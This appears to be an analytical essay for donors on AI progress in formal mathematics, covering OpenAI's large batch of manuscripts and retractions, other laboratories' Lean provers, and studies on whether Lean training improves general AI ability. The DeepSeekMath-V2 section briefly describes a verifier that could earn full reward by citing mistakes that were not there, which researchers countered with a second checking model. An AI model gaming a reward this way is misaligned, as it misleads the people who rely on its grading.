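On October 6, OpenAI published its largest release, 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company consulted the advisory group and drew on the recommendations. OpenAI provided Lean versions of many proofs, promised more, and published ten summaries of the model's reasoning. But it didn't release the prompts or the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Engadget also wrongly says the advisory group confirmed the results. Exame (2026) points out that consulting the group did not imply the group's endorsement.

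The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so if each of the 372 groups answers one of them, it solved roughly 9%. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can estimate how likely the model is to solve a new problem.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, leaving 719, and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that outside experts detected the error behind the withdrawals. A company representative said that OpenAI had released about half the results without fully verifying them.

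About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science. This is a different measure from the 45% of papers that came with some Lean code, because a paper can include code that doesn't prove its main result. Infobae still gave 42% at the end of November, nearly eight weeks later. It may have repeated an old figure, but there is no sign so far that the promised formalizations have changed the total much.

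The share may be much lower in some fields. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts related to his specialty, number theory, and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. The sample is small, but we would expect differences like this because Mathlib covers some fields much better than others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

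OpenAI still doesn't require a published Lean proof before it claims a result. On October 26 it said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. It hasn't released the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it, but first they "would like to be convinced that it is correct."

### The other laboratories

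Anthropic went from working informally to a complete formal proof within about three months. In late summer its staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann Hypothesis, and encouraged it to believe in itself when the first run failed. According to Axios' *AI is changing math*, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and substantially improved a known bound related to the hypothesis. By November Alpöge and Claude had the Lean proof of the hypothesis itself, which outsiders then checked.

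Google DeepMind has continued to work on both formal and informal proofs. In the spring of 2026, Thang Luong presented its agent Aletheia, which writes, checks and revises proofs in prose. He said that claims that AI had conquered mathematics were "not quite precise" (The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026)). In China, DeepSeek and ByteDance have both built Lean provers, and de Moura lists the French laboratory Mistral among Lean's industrial users. Several laboratories have therefore taken up formal proving, although OpenAI and Anthropic have produced the most striking recent results.

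### Writing proofs and maintaining the tools

It now looks very safe to assume that laboratories will improve informal reasoning whether or not donors fund Lean. Outside mathematicians have checked some of the laboratories' results and built on others, so we don't have to rely on the laboratories' announcements. We still don't know whether formal training contributed to the models that produced the prose results, and we can't tell from the results alone.

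The assumption that laboratories would leave formal proving to others has turned out to be wrong, so a grant for a general-purpose prover now does little good or harm. The releases of 2026 are only weak evidence that formal training helps laboratories build general AI, because OpenAI used Lean in them to check finished arguments, which a company could want to do without wanting to train on Lean.

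A laboratory that can write Lean proofs is not necessarily willing to help maintain Lean. OpenAI built a Lean prover in 2022, entered the 2025 Olympiad without Lean, and returned to it in 2026. A company that uses Lean only when it is useful may not keep paying engineers to maintain it. Publishing the August proofs under a free license was generous, but somebody will have to update them as Lean and Mathlib change. There is no record of a gift from OpenAI or Anthropic to the Lean FRO, and the $15 million effort they joined in October mostly pays for events.

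Outsiders still have to check the laboratories' claims, as Bloom and Hansen's team did, and a donor could pay for more of this. If each of OpenAI's 372 groups has one main result, about 156 of those results have Lean versions, and somebody should compare their statements with the papers. Browning and colleagues needed ten months to write and review formal statements for 50 papers. At that rate, a similar team would need about two and a half years for 156 results. Reading a statement should be quicker than writing one, and AI can help with the first pass, but OpenAI produced the manuscripts in less than six weeks.

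## Whether formal training and libraries improve general AI ability

The capability externality of a formal grant depends largely on *c*, the gain in general AI capability from each unit of progress in formal mathematics. Laboratories can use Lean to train models, but *c* is large only if a model that improves at Lean also improves at other things, and *r_c* is low only if laboratories couldn't get the same improvement from other training. Several experiments are relevant to these questions, but most used small models, and none answers them for the largest models.

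### Learning from accepted proofs

In each cycle of training with a verifiable reward, the model receives a formal statement and writes several attempts at a proof, and the kernel accepts or rejects each one. The training software then adjusts the model to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely and attempts like the rejected ones less likely. As the model improves, its trainers add harder statements. The kernel has to be sound, because training rewards whatever it accepts.

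One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

> advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a theorem and the kernel accepts two. If accepted attempts get a reward of 1 and rejected ones get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted attempt has an advantage of about 1.73, and each rejected one about −0.58. Training pushes the model more strongly towards attempts with larger advantages.

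If the kernel rejects all eight attempts or accepts all eight, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that theorem. Trainers therefore need statements that the model can prove some of the time, and these are harder to find for a weak model. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) notes that researchers often gave Lean provers 32 to 1,024 attempts at each theorem in testing, but could rarely run more than 8 to 32 in training. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of finding a proof in eight tries, and about a 3% chance in 32. So Lean's reward is most useful for a model that can already reason fairly well.

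### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, the best-known use of this kind of training. It combined a language model with AlphaZero, a reinforcement learning algorithm that had earlier taught itself chess and Go. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaProof trained on 80 million formal problems, which would be about 80 for each of the roughly one million informal problems Google DeepMind started from.

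AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it could learn even from statements that mistranslation had made false. Each proof or disproof it found made it better at searching for the next one. Google DeepMind ran this process for weeks before the 2024 Olympiad.

AlphaProof also trained on variations of the problems during the contest. It solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points, one short of a gold medal. But people had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while students have nine hours for the whole contest.

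None of these results shows whether AlphaProof got better at anything other than Lean. The announcement reports no tests of it on prose mathematics or programming. Some of its training consisted of days of practice on variations of one problem, which may teach a model little beyond that problem. Google DeepMind was already testing a separate Gemini-based system that reasoned in ordinary language, and said its results on the same Olympiad "showed great promise". A year later, Google reached gold-medal level with proofs written in prose.

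Formal work might still improve general AI in three ways. Training models on whether the kernel accepts their proofs might improve their reasoning in prose, companies might use Mathlib and open provers as data or tools, and the effort to sell verified programming might produce models that program better.

### Using Lean to train a checker of prose

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of whether Lean's verdicts help with prose proofs, but it trained models to check those proofs rather than write them.

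The researchers gave Claude models about 17,800 theorem statements and asked for proofs in numbered steps, each written in both prose and Lean. The models couldn't see Lean's output, so they couldn't repair their mistakes. Lean then checked the steps in order. In one proof, step 5 relied on an unjustified assumption that a certain operation left an element unchanged, so steps 1 to 4 were labeled correct and steps 5 and 6 incorrect. After discarding unsuitable proofs, the researchers had 10,634, with about 152,000 labeled steps. They trained the checkers on the prose and labels, without the Lean code.

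For comparison, the team trained the same small model (4 billion parameters) for the same number of updates on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 step labels written by people. The table gives percentage scores for both trained versions, the untrained model, and Claude Fable 5.1, a commercial model that the team prompted but didn't train. Each test has its own scoring method, so scores aren't comparable across rows.

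| Test | Untrained | Human labels | Lean labels | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 78.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.7 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |

Training on Lean's labels beat training on human labels in four of the five tests. LeanPRM-Bench deserves less weight than the other tests because its proofs came from the same process as the training data. Even without it, the experiment is good evidence that Lean can help train a model that never reads or writes Lean.

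We can't tell how much of the improvement came from Lean, because the two sets of labels covered different proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try having an AI model label the same proofs, which might have worked nearly as well. The Lean labels also relied partly on AI judgment, since a second model decided whether each failure was a mathematical mistake or just bad Lean code. Claude Opus 5 audited 30 steps labeled incorrect for each of the two most common types of mathematical error, and judged 13 of the 30 to be sound in both cases.

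The benefit may also be smaller for stronger models. A version with 8 billion parameters started with higher scores on ProcessBench and PRMBench, and training changed them by no more than 0.4 points, though it improved on the other three tests. Claude Fable 5.1 beat the Lean-trained 4-billion-parameter checker on every test, so a frontier laboratory might gain little from this method. Nobody has reported trying it on a model the size of Claude Fable 5.1.

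Another comparison in the paper suggests that training a model on one skill doesn't automatically improve others. The team trained the same small model to solve mathematical problems, rewarding it for correct final answers. Its success rate rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it got no better at checking proofs and slightly worse on the four outside tests. Since practice at solving problems in prose didn't improve proof checking in prose, we shouldn't assume that practice at Lean will improve a model's other abilities.

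Better checkers could still improve AI capability. The team suggests using them as graders to train provers, and a laboratory could do the same with models that write in prose. The paper's funding reflects both purposes, with some coming from DARPA's program to speed up mathematics and some from an alignment fund of the UK's AI Security Institute. A donor who funds such work to aid human oversight would also be funding a possible training tool.

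### Other signs of transfer

The transfer may extend beyond mathematics. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) reports that step checkers trained on formally verified labels improved on informal mathematics, logic and various other reasoning tasks. According to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, the labels came from Isabelle and Z3, an automatic logic solver. If this result is typical, some of the benefit comes from formal checking in general, and a laboratory could get it without Lean.

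*Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) compares a model trained on prose reasoning with one trained to combine prose with formal checks. The second model did better on samples of 500 problems from each domain tested. But its reasoning included formal checks, so the improvement may have come from using them rather than from learning to reason better without them.

In *Let's Reason Formally*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Kimina-Prover, a model trained to write Lean proofs, on ordinary questions with numerical answers. They rewrote each question as a claim that an answer exists, translated the claim into Lean, and gave the prover both versions. The prover tended to solve the prose question first and write Lean afterwards. A general model, Qwen3-8B, then picked the answer out of the prover's reasoning. With 16 attempts at each question, the two models together solved 89.8%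 of 500 problems, while Qwen3-8B alone solved 85.2%. On 83 competition questions, the scores were 84.3% and 79.5%, respectively.

Without the Lean-trained prover, the score on the larger set was still 88.3%, so most of the improvement there didn't require it. On the competition questions, removing the prover lowered the score to 80.7%, a difference of only three questions. The prover seemed to contribute something, since Qwen3-8B couldn't solve any of the questions that only the combination had solved, even with 64 attempts. But two different models will often solve more problems than one, whatever their training. Wang and colleagues also found that formal training had made the prover so inclined to answer in Lean that it couldn't give a plain answer in the required format.

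### Training a prover without Lean

DeepSeek had already built provers in Lean before it trained a strong prover on prose alone. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to a mostly sound one with minor gaps, and 0 to a fundamentally wrong one.

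The team then trained a verifier to predict the mathematicians' scores. Its reward was 1 minus the size of its error, so predicting 0.5 for a proof that deserved 0 earned half the reward. But the verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while citing a mistake that wasn't there, so the team trained another model to judge whether the mistakes it cited were real. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by that second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

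Next, the verifier graded the proof-writing model's proofs. That model also had to assess its own work, and 24% of its reward depended on the accuracy of that assessment. It therefore received some reward for correctly identifying a mistake, but more for fixing it. As the proofs improved, they became harder to grade, so the team ran the verifier many times on each proof and used the other model to check its objections. This process entirely replaced human graders in the last two rounds of training.

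The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians assessed the final proofs. The model needed a lot of computation. For each hard problem, it kept a pool of 64 proofs, examined each one 64 times, and revised them for up to 16 rounds.

These results show that a laboratory can reach this level without rewarding the model for Lean proofs. At least four of the researchers had also worked on DeepSeek-Prover-V2, so unfamiliarity with Lean doesn't explain their choice not to do so. Lean may still have contributed, because the starting model had already trained on mathematics and code, which may have included Lean. The results also provide little evidence about longer research proofs, for which an AI verifier is more likely to miss a mistake. Shao and colleagues found that the hardest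 Olympiad problems remained difficult for their model.

Simpler rewards have also produced large improvements. According to the same paper, models trained on correct final answers went from poor to nearly perfect results in a year on two competitions, AIME and HMMT. But these models often accept proofs with obvious flaws, so laboratories needed a better way to grade proofs. Either Lean or a prose verifier could do this, which makes *r_c* higher than it would be if Lean were the only good grader.

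### General models make better provers

The evidence that general reasoning helps formal proof is stronger than the evidence for the reverse. Shao and colleagues write that better informal reasoning let DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and ByteDance's Seed-Prover produce substantially more valid Lean proofs with the same computation. The developers hadn't specifically trained the informal part of these systems to prove theorems.

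This fits how people build provers. AlphaProof started with a pretrained language model and relied on Gemini for its translations. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) notes that Harmonic's Aristotle and Seed-Prover add informal lemmas (intermediate results) or long reasoning to their search for formal proofs. Later, Numina-Lean-Agent used no specially trained prover.

Scores on formal and informal tests can't show how much skill at formal mathematics improves informal mathematics, or the reverse. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that the two kinds of test measure different things, and that newer models differ from older ones in their training data, tools and computing budgets. If a new model is better at both Lean and prose mathematics, one skill may have helped the other, or the laboratory may have built a better model overall.

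Still, a donor who funds formal work probably benefits from general AI progress more than they contribute to it, which is some reassurance about the harm their contribution might do.

### Verified programming

Dougherty expected practice with Lean to make models much better at software engineering. The results so far mostly measure how well general models can write verified programs, not whether practice with Lean improves their software engineering.

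In the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested models on 423 tasks that each asked for a program and a Lean proof that it met its specification. With Mathlib search and up to 50 calls to the model per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95.0%. In mid-2025, the best model wrote successful proofs for only 3.6% of the tasks in Verina. The two sets of tasks differ, so these figures don't measure the rate of progress, but models have clearly become much better at proving facts about programs.

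Better tools and repeated attempts seem to explain much of the improvement. When Yao repeated an older test without letting models reason at length, newer American commercial models did about as well as their predecessors. Scores rose greatly once a model could search Mathlib, read Lean's error messages and try again. Yao didn't report how much of this gain came from searching Mathlib, so crediting the library with all of it would be wrong.

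None of this shows whether writing proofs makes a model better at ordinary programming. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon Web Services and the University of Illinois, comes closer to testing this by using Lean to help train agents for ordinary software work. The study had each agent plan its task in stages, such as finding the cause of a bug, and used Lean to describe what should be true before and after each stage. Training rewarded the agent for finishing the task and, to a lesser extent, for completing individual stages.

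With GRPO, a model can't learn from the final results if every attempt at a task fails, even though some attempts may have got further than others. The extra stage rewards help with this weakness. The team used them only when all attempts had failed or at least 75% had succeeded. It also penalized actions that only appeared thorough, such as running the same test repeatedly.

Across three tests of software and terminal work, the trained models beat their starting models by an average of 9.89 points, a substantial gain in a commercially valuable ability. But Lean was only part of the grading system, and the agents weren't learning to write Lean proofs. Python code performed some of the checks, and an AI judge handled those that required interpretation. The gain also includes the effect of ordinary training on whether the agent finished the task. The Lean conditions could perhaps have been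 written in another language, and a larger library of mathematics probably wouldn't have helped.

Verified programming could also increase AI capability by making money. If customers trust AI-written code more because it comes with proofs, companies will sell more of it and can spend the revenue on better models. This would happen even if training on proofs didn't improve models' ordinary coding. We don't yet have the sales figures to estimate the size of this effect.

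### What laboratories take from Mathlib

Google DeepMind thanked the contributors to Lean and Mathlib, "without whom AlphaProof wouldn't have been possible". It also credited nine people as Lean experts, including Oliver Nash, who later helped explain the Mathlib Initiative to the Lean community. So a frontier laboratory benefited from volunteers' work and from the help of some of the people who knew that work best.

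Another grant to Mathlib might not help AI laboratories much. They will have the existing library whatever donors do, so the grant's effect depends on how much they would gain from what it adds. If a grant made Mathlib grow 10% faster than its average rate for a year, it would add about 24,000 extra lines, or roughly 1% of the library's present size. Most Olympiad problems wouldn't need those lines. If they defined objects in symplectic geometry, they would help a company working on that subject, but the company might be able to write them itself.

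The ideal evidence would be a count of which Mathlib theorems and definitions the laboratories' proofs use, but nobody seems to have published one. A file can import all of Mathlib and use only a few facts from it, so a list of imports isn't enough. Someone could trace the library facts behind each published proof and look up when Mathlib added them. If most predate the recent grants, those grants probably did little to speed up the laboratories' proofs.

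Lean projects can also serve as training data. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) collected 4,076 examples of how formal versions of research mathematics differ from the original text. After training on some of the projects, a model completed 20% of proofs in the others, up from 11%, and 39% of its statements agreed with the project's own version, up from 30%. Training a model only to predict the differences barely helped, so the benefit seems to have come from the Lean code itself.

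Every public Lean project, even one written only to check a theorem, can therefore make models somewhat better at writing Lean. Better translation could give laboratories more problems for training. But the researchers measured the improvement only in Lean, so the study doesn't show any gain in general ability.

Public data probably matters more to small research groups than to laboratories. The 100,000 formal problems and proofs that Project Numina hoped to write would equal about 0.125% of the 80 million problems reported for AlphaProof. Human-written problems may be more useful than machine translations, but Google could produce more training material than any donor would pay people to write. By contrast, 98% of the proofs in LeanPRM came from two public collections. The experiment would have been much harder for a group of university researchers without them.

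*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) acknowledges support from the AI for Math Fund for its work on efficient formal proving, so a gift to that fund may help pay for a new model as well as for libraries.

### A cleaner test

Nobody seems to have published a clean test of whether training on Lean proofs improves a model's general abilities. Such a test would train several copies of one model, with the same problems and the same amount of computation, but with different graders:

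- One copy would write Lean proofs, graded by the kernel.
- Another would write prose proofs, graded by an AI verifier.
- A third would receive both kinds of training in equal parts.
- A fourth would receive no further training.

The researchers would then test every copy, without access to Lean, on prose mathematics, ordinary programming and unrelated reasoning. They would repeat the experiment with models of several sizes and make sure the test problems weren't in the training data.

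The most important comparison for a donor is between the copy trained on prose alone and the copy trained on both, because laboratories already have prose graders and the donor needs to know what Lean adds. If the copy trained on both did clearly better on programming and unrelated reasoning, *c* would be larger than the present evidence suggests, and *r_c* would be lower.

Even a clear result would apply to Lean training as a whole, not to a particular grant. To estimate what a grant to Mathlib adds, researchers could train two more copies of the model on Lean, one with the current library and one with the version from two years earlier. If both performed about equally well outside Lean, a donor could be fairly confident that recent additions hadn't contributed much to general capability through training.

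A safety-minded donor could pay for a small version of this experiment, since university researchers have already run similar comparisons on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The result might not hold for models hundreds of times larger. Publishing it would also carry some risk, because a strong positive result would give every laboratory a reason to train on more Lean. The donor might want to decide beforehand who will see the results.
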